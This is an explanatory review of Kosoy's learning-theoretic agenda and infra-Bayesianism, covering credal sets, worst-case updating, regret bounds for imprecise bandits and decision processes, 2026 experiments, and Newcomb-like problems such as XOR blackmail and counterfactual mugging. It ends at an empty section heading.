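*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* names five key problems, all of them gaps in AIXI or in our understanding of agents like it. The second, which has several parts, is to find frequentist guarantees, of which regret bounds are the most common kind. The table roughly matches the five problems to the four groups of problems in *Embedded Agency*. The match is not exact because Kosoy starts from AIXI's defects, while Demski and Garrabrant start from Emmy's situation.

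| Key problem | What is missing | Closest group in *Embedded Agency* | About non-realizability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational limits | Hypotheses rich enough for the real world and cheap enough to plan with | Embedded world-models | No, though these limits are what cause it |
| Frequentist guarantees: traps | A standard of success for worlds with permanent mistakes | No close match | No |
| Frequentist guarantees: passwords | A fair standard for simple worlds that hide a random password | No close match | No |
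| Frequentist guarantees: non-realizability | Bounds for agents whose true environment is not in the hypothesis class | Embedded world-models, and decision theory where predictors are involved | Yes |
| Frequentist guarantees: several agents | Bounds for learners that face one another | Decision theory, embedded world-models | Partly |
| Value ontology | Goals about things the agent never observes, such as how many people have malaria | Embedded world-models, robust delegation | No |
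| Cartesian privilege | A measure of simplicity that doesn't centre on the agent's own observations | Embedded world-models | No |
| Descriptive agent theory | A way to tell which systems are agents and what they want | Subsystem alignment, robust delegation | No |

Non-realizability is one difficulty within one of the five problems, and it makes the case of several agents harder. Kosoy thinks traps and passwords show a fault in how people usually define guarantees, whereas non-realizability may show a fault in the agent.

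Cartesian privilege is the item closest to Demski and Garrabrant's complaint about dualistic agents, and Kosoy cites their earlier work on it. Physicists call a theory simple when the equations for its particles or fields are short. AIXI instead judges a theory by a description roughly like equations for the colours that reach one person's retina, which would be extremely complicated. Kosoy addresses this with a separate theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism.

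None of the five problems is about when an agent should trust a successor, which Demski has since made a main topic. Kosoy brings up self-improvement only later, as a possible research direction. Her proposal for telling which systems are agents also has little to do with learning. It scores a policy by how well it serves some goal under some prior, with a penalty for goals and priors that are contrived to fit, and it involves no regret bound. "Learning" describes where the programme came from better than it describes this method, so success on this problem would be weak evidence that embedded agency reduces to learning theory.

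### How the claim has changed

The idea of a hypothesis that leaves part of the world open draws partly on MIRI's work on logic. According to MIRI's notice of Kosoy's paper *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, she built on logical induction to get a theory purely about learning. With it, an agent can make predictions about environments at least as complex as itself. The result covered prediction but not yet action. When Kosoy set out her wider agenda in 2018, she saw it as somewhat opposed to MIRI's logical approach.

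In 2019 she extended the claim to decision theory, with varying confidence. In the heterodox comment, she applied it to repeated versions of Newcomb's problem and one other puzzle, but was unsure how to handle cooperation between agents that reason alike. In another comment from about that time, she wrote that agents with incomplete models automatically solve every Newcomb-like problem. She added embedded agency as a whole later and more tentatively, and Appel and Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) listed it among the applications that were still speculative.

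Kosoy made the boldest version of this case in the 2021 interview, where she said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", then corrected this to a very large class of them. The exceptions are cases where the environment responds to what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. At the time, she had a plan for embedded agency in general but no results to report.

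In her 2023 report, Kosoy made a broader claim in a more modest tone. She warned readers not to equate her agenda with infra-Bayesianism, which is only one part of it. She wrote that nothing so far had cast doubt on the whole enterprise, but that most of the work was still ahead. Reviewing the report in late 2024, she conjectured that a set of axioms singles out the worst-case rule that infra-Bayesian agents follow. A proof would ease the worry that the rule is arbitrary.

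The two research programmes have since moved closer together. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), with Appel as first author, gives a general theory of regret bounds for imprecise hypotheses. The algorithm behind its upper bound forms beliefs much as logical induction does and then acts on them. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) presents the theory to newcomers as a response to non-realizability, which is still its clearest motivation.

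Kosoy now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where her only colleague is Appel. Her funding proposal for a third researcher, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, reports spending of about $400,000 over the past year, partly funded by MIRI. The group's three main subjects are how several learners can deal with one another, how learners can exploit the fact that the world is built from parts, and metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the output. Kosoy expects work on these agents to explain logical uncertainty and how an agent can find its way around traps, though she wrote in her 2024 review that an in-depth analysis was still to come.

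## How learning with imprecise hypotheses works, and what has been proved

Suppose an infinite sequence of bits has a 0 at every even position, while the bits at odd positions follow no rule that the learner can describe. A person would soon learn the rule for the even positions and ignore the bits at odd positions. An ordinary hypothesis can't ignore them, because it is a probability distribution over whole sequences and must assign probabilities to those bits too.

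If the learner treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and 70% of them turn out to be 1, the evidence against this hypothesis grows without limit, even though it describes the even bits perfectly. Mixing hypotheses doesn't help, because a weighted average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, and every distribution fails on some sequence that obeys the rule. One such sequence has a 0 at each even position and, at each odd position, the opposite of the bit the learner would guess from that distribution, so the learner gets every odd bit wrong.

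A credal set can express the rule that every even bit is 0 without constraining the odd bits. The set consists of all distributions that give the rule probability 1. It is convex, because a mixture of two such distributions also gives the rule probability 1. For each way of filling the odd positions, the set contains a distribution that gives that filling probability 1. Nothing at an odd position can therefore count against the set, but a single 1 at an even position refutes it.

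A Bayesian may still learn the even bits. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) describes a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighting all computable sequences by simplicity. If every even bit is 0, the probability it assigns to a 0 at the next even position approaches 1, whatever the odd bits are. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane left open whether it also learns the pattern when each even bit is 0 only with some fixed probability. Matolcsi thinks it probably does, but that this is hard to prove. The credal set makes the rule itself a hypothesis, so the learner's success with it doesn't depend on a difficult theorem.

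### Acting on the worst case

The value of a reward f under a credal set K is its lowest expected value over the set:

E_K[f] = min E_μ[f], over all μ in K.

Maximin means choosing the option for which this number is highest. A player who can bet a dollar at even money on each bit, or sit out, follows maximin by betting on 0 at the even positions and sitting out the odd ones.

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value the red and black bets on each urn equally, but pay less for either bet on the unknown urn. No single probability explains this. If red has probability q in the unknown urn, the two bets on it are worth 100q and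 100(1 − q) dollars, which add up to $100, the same total as for the known urn.

Now suppose the player's credal set lets q be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Bets on red and black are then worth $40 each, because the worst case is q = 0.4 for red and q = 0.6 for black. The bets on the known urn are worth $50 each. Unlike a Bayesian, this player can gain by randomizing. Picking the colour by flipping a fair coin raises the value for the unknown urn to $50, because the chance of winning is then one half whatever q is.

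Writers on infra-Bayesianism often describe the worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the member of the credal set that is worst for the agent. The mathematics is the same as for a two-player zero-sum game. Kosoy explains that Murphy only represents caution about uncertainty that can't be put into numbers, and the theory doesn't assume that the world is hostile.

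### Laws, priors and regret

An agent that acts also needs hypotheses about what its actions lead to. In infra-Bayesianism, such a hypothesis is called a law, and it assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories. An ordinary environment is a law whose credal sets each contain one distribution. Λ(π) may depend on the whole policy, not only on the actions the agent actually takes, so a law can also describe a world containing a predictor.

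If R is the agent's total reward, the value of a policy under a law is its worst case,

V(π, Λ) = min E_μ[R], over all μ in Λ(π),

and infra-Bayesian regret is how far this falls short of the best worst case that any policy achieves:

Reg(π, Λ) = max V(π′, Λ) − V(π, Λ), over all policies π′.

A class of laws is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes the regret per step approach zero for every law in the class as the agent's horizon grows.

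The agent may also have a prior that gives each law a weight w. It then maximizes the weighted average of V(π, Λ), so it averages across laws like a Bayesian but takes the worst case within each one. This also minimizes the weighted average of regret. Since regret is never negative, an average regret of ε means that the regret under a law of weight w is at most ε/w. For example, if the average is 2 coins and a law has weight one tenth, the agent's regret under that law is at most 20 coins. So an agent that follows the best policy for its prior learns every law in a learnable class, as long as the class is countable and each law has positive weight.

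### Updating without abandoning a good plan

Updating a credal set in the obvious way, by conditioning each of its distributions separately (ordinary Bayesian updating), can make an agent abandon its own best plan.

Suppose a machine shows a green or a red light, each with probability one half. On green it makes a payment and the game ends. On red the player chooses between a gamble and a safe $3. The player's credal set contains two distributions, P and Q, and all mixtures of them.

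| | Payment on green | Gamble on red | Safe choice on red | Average if the plan is to gamble | Average if the plan is to play safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $0 | $6 | $3 | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Q | $10 | $0 | $3 | $5.00 | $6.50 |
| Worst case | | | | $3.00 | $1.50 |

Before the light comes on, the best plan is to gamble on red. If the light then turns red and the player conditions P and Q separately, the gamble is worth $6 under P and $0 under Q. Its worst case is therefore $0, so the player takes the safe $3 instead. The plan already allowed for a red light, and by the player's earlier standard, switching cuts the value of the game from $3.00 to $1.50. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

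Conditioning goes wrong here because it discards the $10 that Q would have paid on green. Q was not the worst case for the gamble because of that payment. Kosoy and Appel introduced a more general object, the infradistribution, which retains this payment. Each member of an infradistribution consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and gives a reward f the value λE_μ[f] + b. The value of f under the whole infradistribution is the lowest of these values.

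Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]),

where L is 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and g is the reward. In words, the agent keeps the part of each distribution that fits the observation and adds to the offset whatever reward it expected from the rest.

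After the red light, P and Q each have a scale of ½. P's offset is 0, and Q's is $5, half of the $10. The gamble is worth the smaller of ½ × 6 + 0 and ½ × 0 + 5, which is $3.00. The safe choice is worth the smaller of ½ × 3 + 0 and ½ × 3 + 5, which is $1.50. These are the same values as before the light came on, so the player keeps to the plan. A final rescaling doubles both values here but doesn't change their ranking.

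With only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. With more than one, the drawback of consistency is that the offset depends on the rewards, so two agents that start with the same credal set and see the same evidence can end up with different beliefs if their rewards differ.

### Slot machines with imprecise payouts

The easiest learning result is about a row of slot machines where each arm has a credal set instead of a fixed payout rate. On every pull, Murphy may choose any distribution in that arm's set. The player usually pulls the arm with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often.

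Matolcsi explains why this is enough. Suppose the best arm guarantees an average of 0.4 coins. Its observed average then settles at 0.4 or above, and the player leaves it only for an arm with a higher average. Murphy can make a poor arm pay well for a while to attract the player, but the player collects those payouts. When the payouts stop, that arm's average falls and the player moves on. The player therefore averages at least 0.4 coins in the long run.

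This argument requires a fairly small number of arms. Kosoy's thesis allows infinitely many, as in its example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a stable number of leisure trips on average, but they divide them between the beach and the cinema for unpredictable reasons, which may include the lights. The usual bandit theory assumes that each setting has a fixed average result. Adversarial bandit theory drops that assumption, but with infinitely many arms it requires the reward to vary with the settings in some regular way. That requirement may fail here, because drivers may change their habits abruptly once a red light gets too long. An imprecise hypothesis can specify the total number of trips without specifying how they are divided.

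Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that the data haven't ruled out. It optimistically picks the one that guarantees the highest reward, meaning the reward that the hypothesis's best arm would earn in the worst case the hypothesis allows. It plays that arm until the results shorten the list substantially, then picks again.

Kosoy proved that expected regret over N pulls grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors, as it does for ordinary bandits. If there is a clear enough gap between good and bad choices, regret grows only logarithmically. The multiplier on √N depends on the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space and on two geometric quantities, one measuring how the hypotheses are scaled and the other measuring the angle at which the credal sets meet the edge of the space of outcomes. She also proved that any bound of this kind must depend on both geometric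 quantities.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an arm.
- The restrictions are equations and not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too sharply.
- The hypotheses form a bounded region of a finite-dimensional space, and the equations depend linearly on the position in that region.

The ban on inequalities is a serious restriction, because a lot of partial knowledge takes the form "this works at least 60% of the time". Kosoy shows that the ban can't simply be dropped. For one natural family of inequalities in D dimensions, regret over N pulls must grow roughly as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions, that is N^0.9. Ignoring constants, this gives a regret of about 250,000 over a million pulls, compared with 1,000 for √N.

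### Longer decisions

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a more general theory. In each round the agent takes an action, receives an observation and computes its reward. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set over observations. The environment may select any distribution in that set, and its selection can depend on the agent's past behaviour. A round can be a whole episode of many steps, in which case the "action" is the agent's policy for that episode.

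Their algorithm has two parts. The first estimates the outcome of each action and works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds contradict it. Another bettor, a pessimist, makes money when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit forever, so the odds can't stay badly wrong. For a finite list of hypotheses, the total error grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, much as it does for a Bayesian.

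The second part chooses actions. It weighs the regret the agent might suffer now against what the agent would learn about which hypotheses are true. Appel and Kosoy define a number that measures how much regret the agent can suffer when it can't yet tell some hypotheses apart. If the agent's estimates improve, and this number shrinks fast enough as they do, regret over T rounds grows no faster than some fixed power of T below 1. If the number shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this. There is a gap between the upper and lower bounds on regret, which in one case are T^(3/4) and T^(1/2).

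Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to robust Markov decision processes, in which there are finitely many states and each action leads to a credal set over next states. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. But the new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm achieves regret of order √T in this setting.

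They compare the agent with the best worst-case performance because a more demanding comparison can rule out a useful bound. Research on adversarial environments usually compares the agent with the best action in hindsight, but for some robust decision processes, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Matolcsi mentions a related theorem by Kosoy. It covers laws with finitely many hidden states where the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does, so there are no traps. Such laws suit an agent that is too small for a detailed model. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, an introduction to them, shows how an agent can merge many states of a detailed model into a few, use credal sets to cover the lost detail, and still have a guarantee for the original world.

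### Predicting a set of possibilities

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without probabilities or actions. A hypothesis gives a set of labels that may come next, and the learner also predicts a set. The prediction counts as correct if it includes the label that appears and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, if a Python file begins with "2=", the next character must be another "=", but after "2==" many characters are possible.

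In the classical theory, where each hypothesis allows one label, the number of mistakes over N predictions either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that when hypotheses can allow a set of labels, the number of mistakes can also grow roughly as √N, and no other growth rate is possible.

Her example of this third case has labels 0 and 1. One unknown item always gets the label 1, and every other item may get either. Each time a learner predicts "either" for the special item, it makes a mistake because it should have ruled out 0, but it can't detect this from the labels. It has to decide how many 1s in a row are enough to rule out 0. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, and the learner switches to predicting "only 1" for an item after seeing it labeled 1 a hundred times in a row. It makes at most 100 mistakes on the special item. At most 100 other items can appear often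 enough to mislead it, and it makes one mistake on each. The total is at most 200, or twice the square root of 10,000.

This theory still assumes that one hypothesis on the list is true, meaning that it never rules out what actually happens. Kosoy leaves open the case where none is true, and reports that her first attempts suggest the classical methods don't work there.

### The 2026 experiments

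Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the corner points of an infradistribution, because the worst case always lies at one of them. In four ordinary two-armed bandit problems, they gave the agent a single distribution with the same prior as a Bayesian agent, and the two behaved identically, as expected.

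In another test, an unknown mechanism could change both arms' payout rates before every pull, within a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees a rate of at least 0.4. It could lose at most 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, when arm 1 paid 0.7 and arm 2 paid 0.4. A Bayesian agent that always pulls arm 1 can lose 0.5 per pull. But the Bayesian agents in this test had priors that put all their weight on a single corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

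They consider it correct that their agent never switches, even if arm 1 keeps paying more. The regret bound doesn't require this. The player who follows the best record also averages at least 0.4 in the long run, and would earn more for as long as arm 1 paid well.

The most informative test had one arm that gave a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and another that did so on 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst case about whether the world was risky, but used an ordinary prior for which arm was better. The Bayesian agents also had a prior for the chance of being in a risky world. The table shows the agents that always chose the action that looked best.

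| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Rate of catastrophes | Median final regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent was far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with an accurate prior, and much worse when the world was usually safe. Like insurance, this trade-off is good for someone who has no idea how likely the danger is. These results aren't evidence that the agent learns better in general, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret still grows in proportion to time. They also ran the agent on Newcomb's problem, but gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

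### What the worst case doesn't promise

Matolcsi's main criticism is that low infra-Bayesian regret guarantees very little, because it ensures only the worst-case value of some true hypothesis. If the environment allows a higher value, the agent may not achieve it.

In one of Matolcsi's examples, with numbers added here, an agent loses 3 points for each rainy day and 1 point for each day it touches a hot stove. Its actions don't affect the weather, so it should never touch the stove. Its hypotheses give only a range for the chance of rain each day. One foolish policy is to touch the stove every day until rain and sun stop strictly alternating, and never again after that.

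This policy has low regret under every one of the hypotheses. If the range excludes certain rain or certain sun, a long alternating run is extremely unlikely, whatever Murphy does. If the range excludes neither, Murphy can produce the pattern but has no reason to, because the agent loses 3 a day in constant rain and only 2.5 a day on average in alternating weather (1.5 from the weather and 1 from the stove). In a world where rain and sun really do alternate, the agent burns its hand every day and loses 2.5 a day when it could have lost 1.5, but this is still better than the 3 that the theory guarantees.

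Ordinary learning theory has the same problem, and Matolcsi shows that imprecise hypotheses can reduce it. Suppose it rains exactly on the days whose number isn't divisible by any square larger than 1, which is about 61% of days. No precise hypothesis with finitely many states describes this pattern. But a simple law covers most of it: it never rains on days divisible by 4 or 9, and anything may happen on the others. Under this law, Murphy can make it rain on two thirds of days, and the agent then loses 2 a day. If the agent touched the stove whenever it saw the true pattern, Murphy could produce that pattern and make the agent lose about 2.8 a day. An agent with low regret under this law therefore can't have this habit. Matolcsi sees the theory's main hope as finding a fairly small set of rough laws that could cover any environment the agent is likely to meet.

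The remaining difficulty is unexplained good luck. In Matolcsi's parody, an agent has learned that the stove always burns. When the rain stops, it concludes that an evil deity is trying to trick it into touching the stove, so it refuses. When it then finds a coin in its pocket, it decides that too much has gone well for this to be a trick. None of its hypotheses fit any longer, so it reasons that it might as well celebrate by touching the stove.

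Matolcsi doubts that the problem can be fixed by adding laws that limit how bad everything else can be on average. A limit over a fixed number of days fails if the good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole life can make learning impossible. Suppose a law allows the stove to burn the agent on half the days of its life, after which the stove turns things to gold. The agent can only test this by spending half its life getting burned.

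Kosoy replied that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, and that people who experimented with chemicals once looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring, and that the weather shouldn't affect what it has learned about stoves. Kosoy then granted that the regret bound doesn't rule out the behaviour, but argued that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis gave it a reason to. She also proposed a stricter requirement, that the agent's policy remain best when a little noise is added to the world. She soon withdrew it, because two laws can both be true of the same world even when no single policy is best for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses can never be sure that touching the stove has no hidden benefit.

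The appeal to natural algorithms is plausible, but it is in tension with Kosoy's own rule of putting properties before mechanisms. If a regret bound allows the foolish policy, the bound leaves out part of what makes an agent good.

### The distance to a general guarantee

An imprecise learner can trivially avoid non-realizability by including the hypothesis that anything may happen. This hypothesis is true in every world, but it guarantees nothing, because its worst case is the worst possible outcome. The learner's guarantee therefore depends on its most favourable true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under all its hypotheses earns about as much reward as that hypothesis guarantees, or more. A richer set of hypotheses gives a better guarantee but is harder to learn and to compute with.

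None of the theorems shows that a manageable list of hypotheses would guarantee much in the physical world. They cover bandits, worlds with finitely many states, and families of hypotheses with a convenient geometry, and they assume that no mistake is permanent. Matolcsi doubts that theory can identify a realistic list. Kosoy thinks it is natural to assume that one exists, because simple algorithms such as deep learning work well in many different fields, and there is probably a mathematical reason for this. Her argument is a reason to keep looking for such a list, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

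Agnostic learning is another response to non-realizability. It keeps precise hypotheses and asks the agent to do nearly as well as it would if the closest one were true. In reinforcement learning, such a bound typically has the form

regret ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + c·ε·T,

where T is the number of steps, ε is the distance between the true environment and the closest hypothesis, and c is a constant. If ε is 0.01 and c is 1, the agent may lose an extra 100 coins over 10,000 steps. Unlike the infra-Bayesian bound, this one compares the agent with the best it could have done in the actual environment, so it would rule out the daily burns if the agent had a hypothesis close to the true weather.

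Appel and Kosoy object that this approach usually needs a hypothesis that is nearly right in every state of the world, while realistic approximations tend to fail outside certain regions. They add that most of the work concerns methods that don't model the environment. The first problem arises in the bit sequence, where a hypothesis that treats the odd bits as coin flips is far from a world in which those bits are fixed. ε is therefore large, and the bound guarantees almost nothing, even for bets on the even bits. A player who uses the credal set is guaranteed to win all of those bets.

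Imprecise hypotheses can also imitate the agnostic approach. To do this, one replaces a precise hypothesis with the set of all distributions that differ from it by at most ε in the probability of any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst case in this set is at most ε per step below the original value, much like the agnostic allowance. Appel and Kosoy use similar enlarged hypotheses in one of their proofs to cover an infinite class with a finite list. The agent's list must still include a hypothesis with a large enough ε, and a hypothesis guarantees less as its ε grows.

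## Whether an agent can learn its way through problems with predictors

Kosoy's simplest claim about predictors, from the 2019 discussion under Finnveden's post, is that any reinforcement learning algorithm that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly will learn to take one box. The agent will believe that taking one box makes the money appear, which is physically false but does not reduce its reward.

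*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports a small experiment that fits this picture. Unmodified learning algorithms faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma and settled on the actions with the highest expected utility. But the claim is not true of every predictor, and the exceptions depend on what the predictor can see.

### Seeing the choice or seeing the odds

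In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied games whose rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the first box holds 10 or nothing and the second always holds 5. The agent may choose at random, taking only the first box with probability p. Omega, the predictor, knows p but can't predict the outcome of the random choice, so it fills the first box with probability p.

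Taking one box then pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5. The agent's overall average is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Chance of taking one box | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that keeps a running average of the payoff from each action always finds that taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, so it takes both more and more often, and its income falls from 9.5 to 5. Each time it takes both, it profits from its reputation for taking one, but it loses that reputation by acting on what it has learned. The security guard who experiments with theft on random days has the same problem.

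Bell and colleagues proved that this result is general. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available to an agent with that policy. Suppose a learner estimates the value of each action, its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, and it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. It can then settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. In this game, the only such policy is to take both boxes every time. The theorem covers standard methods such as Q-learning, as long as they keep trying every action. A learner that stops exploring can stay with one box, but only because it no longer finds out what taking both would pay.

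In other games the learner may not settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities it expects the agent to be in, and the best policy is to pick a city by tossing a fair coin. An agent that nearly always picks the action with the higher estimated value never chooses evenly between the cities, so its policy keeps changing.

If Omega foresees the choice itself, this becomes an ordinary learning problem, because taking one box always gives 10 and taking both always gives 5. Omega doesn't have to be perfect. With accuracy α, one box gives 10α on average and both give 15 − 10α, so one box is better whenever α is above 75%. Kosoy's claim therefore holds for a predictor that sees how the agent's coin lands, but not for one that sees only how the coin is weighted. Bell and colleagues think the second kind is more realistic for AI. A program can make choices that look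 random, while anyone with its source code may be able to work out the probabilities.

Kosoy had seen this difficulty in 2019. She pointed out that perfect prediction requires either an agent that doesn't randomize or a predictor with access to the agent's random bits. She wrote that if Omega responds to a probability instead, the agent will find it hard to learn this from experience. She thought an imprecise hypothesis could express the rule, but expected the hypothesis to be complex and hard to learn.

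Going by the table, if the agent kept p at 90% for a thousand rounds and then at 10% for another thousand, its average would fall from 9.5 to 5.5. To learn from that drop, it would have to compare whole policies, as an infra-Bayesian agent does. Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent against a predictor that reads the policy, with 10 in the first box and 1 in the second. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal, but they had given it the predictor's rule in advance.

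### Blackmail by a predictor

XOR blackmail is a problem in which evidential decision theory gives bad advice. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true:

- There are no termites, and the owner will pay.
- There are termites, and the owner won't pay.

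Paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. An owner who always pays gets the letter in the 99% of rounds without termites. That owner loses an average of $10,990 a round, $990 to the blackmailer and $10,000 to termites. An owner who never pays loses only the $10,000.

But an owner who looks only at rounds with a letter will think that paying works. In those rounds, owners who paid lost $1,000 and owners who refused lost $1,000,000, because those who refuse get the letter only when the house has termites. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying. Finnveden thought that reinforcement learners without a model of the world would follow evidential decision theory in most or all situations. Here, that would cost them $990 a round.

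Kosoy's solution uses two imprecise hypotheses. According to the termite hypothesis, termites come with probability p and cost the owner c, regardless of whether a letter arrives or the owner pays. The hypothesis doesn't specify how often letters arrive. An owner who never pays loses an average of pc, or $10,000, a round, however often letters arrive. An owner who pays could lose an average of $11,000 a round, since a letter might come every time.

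According to the payment hypothesis, there are no termites if the owner pays. This is wrong about causes, but it fits everything the owner will ever observe. It also doesn't specify whether a letter arrives, and without a letter the owner has nothing to pay. In the worst case, no letter arrives and the house has termites, so the hypothesis guarantees the owner only −c, or −$1,000,000.

An agent that learns the termite hypothesis must average at least −$10,000 a round in the long run. Termites already cost that much on average, so it can't keep paying the blackmailer too. The payment hypothesis sets a much lower minimum, −$1,000,000, so it has no effect on what the agent eventually does.

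The payment hypothesis still loses if we make it more precise by adding that letters arrive in 99% of rounds, as they do for an owner who always pays. It then guarantees −$990 for the rounds with letters and −$10,000 for the rest. The total, −$10,990, is below what the termite hypothesis guarantees.

This is the best example of Kosoy's approach, because the agent needs only a true and very simple hypothesis about termites and a prior from which it can learn that hypothesis. It doesn't have to understand the blackmailer or be told which correlations are causal.

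### Counterfactual mugging with and without commitments

In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin and asks the player for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives the player $1,000,000, but only if the player would have paid after heads. The termite trick doesn't work here, because the reward after tails depends on what the player would have done after heads. In 2019, none of Kosoy's hypotheses could express that dependence.

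At the time, she suggested letting the agent commit itself before the coin toss. A commitment is an action, so the agent can observe its results. After tails, it gets a million dollars in rounds where it has committed to pay and nothing in the other rounds. From this it can learn Omega's rule.

Demski worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough about the world and be stuck with them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments must expire after a finite time. Demski didn't like an arbitrary cutoff, and Kosoy thought the agent might be able to choose one as it went along. Demski agreed that it could set a time limit, or even a date by which it would choose one. However, the less an agent thinks before fixing its policy for a given day, the closer it seems to come to the policy that would have looked best in advance, but the longer it takes to become any good. Demski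 wanted to judge a commitment scheme by whether it helps the agent achieve a good regret bound, rather than build commitments into the definition of regret.

Kosoy didn't claim that every sophisticated agent has to be able to make commitments. She wasn't convinced that counterfactual mugging is a fair problem, meaning one that a good agent ought to solve. An agent that expected to face it could always build a successor that could make commitments.

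By 2021 she no longer needed commitments, because she had found a way to put Omega's rule into a hypothesis. As she explained on AXRP, the hypothesis doesn't specify what Omega predicts, so Murphy may choose any prediction, and Omega then acts on it. If the agent later contradicts the prediction, the hypothesis gives the agent infinite reward.

The infinite reward never conflicts with experience, absurd as it sounds, because Omega doesn't make mistakes. The reward is there to influence planning. The agent prepares for the worst case, which is never infinite reward, so it plans as though Omega will be right.

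| | Murphy has Omega predict "pays" | Murphy has Omega predict "refuses" | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay after heads | $499,950 | Infinite, because heads would expose the error | $499,950 |
| Agent would refuse after heads | Infinite, because heads would expose the error | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays. Kosoy introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device, but she and Appel later found a more natural version in which a false prediction leads to an empty credal set. An empty set represents a contradiction, which the hypothesis rules out entirely. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent's plans are the same in both versions.

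In Newcomb's problem, this makes the agent behave exactly like an evidential decision theorist who is certain that Omega is never wrong, as acknowledged in a reply in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*. The two differ in counterfactual mugging. After the coin lands heads, an evidential decision theorist compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. The infra-Bayesian agent still pays, because its updating rule includes what its policy would have earned after tails.

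Kosoy claims that in repeated play the agent will converge to the payoff that UDT recommends aiming for, provided its prior includes the relevant hypothesis. Part of her 2019 objection therefore still applies, because the new theory explains how an agent can represent Omega's rule and profit from it, but not how the agent would come to consider the rule. Experience does offer a clue, since over a thousand rounds an agent that always pays collects about 500 million dollars and one that always refuses collects nothing. The agent has to compare long stretches of play under different policies to find the pattern, as it does with the predictor that sees only the odds.

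### Predictions that nothing can test

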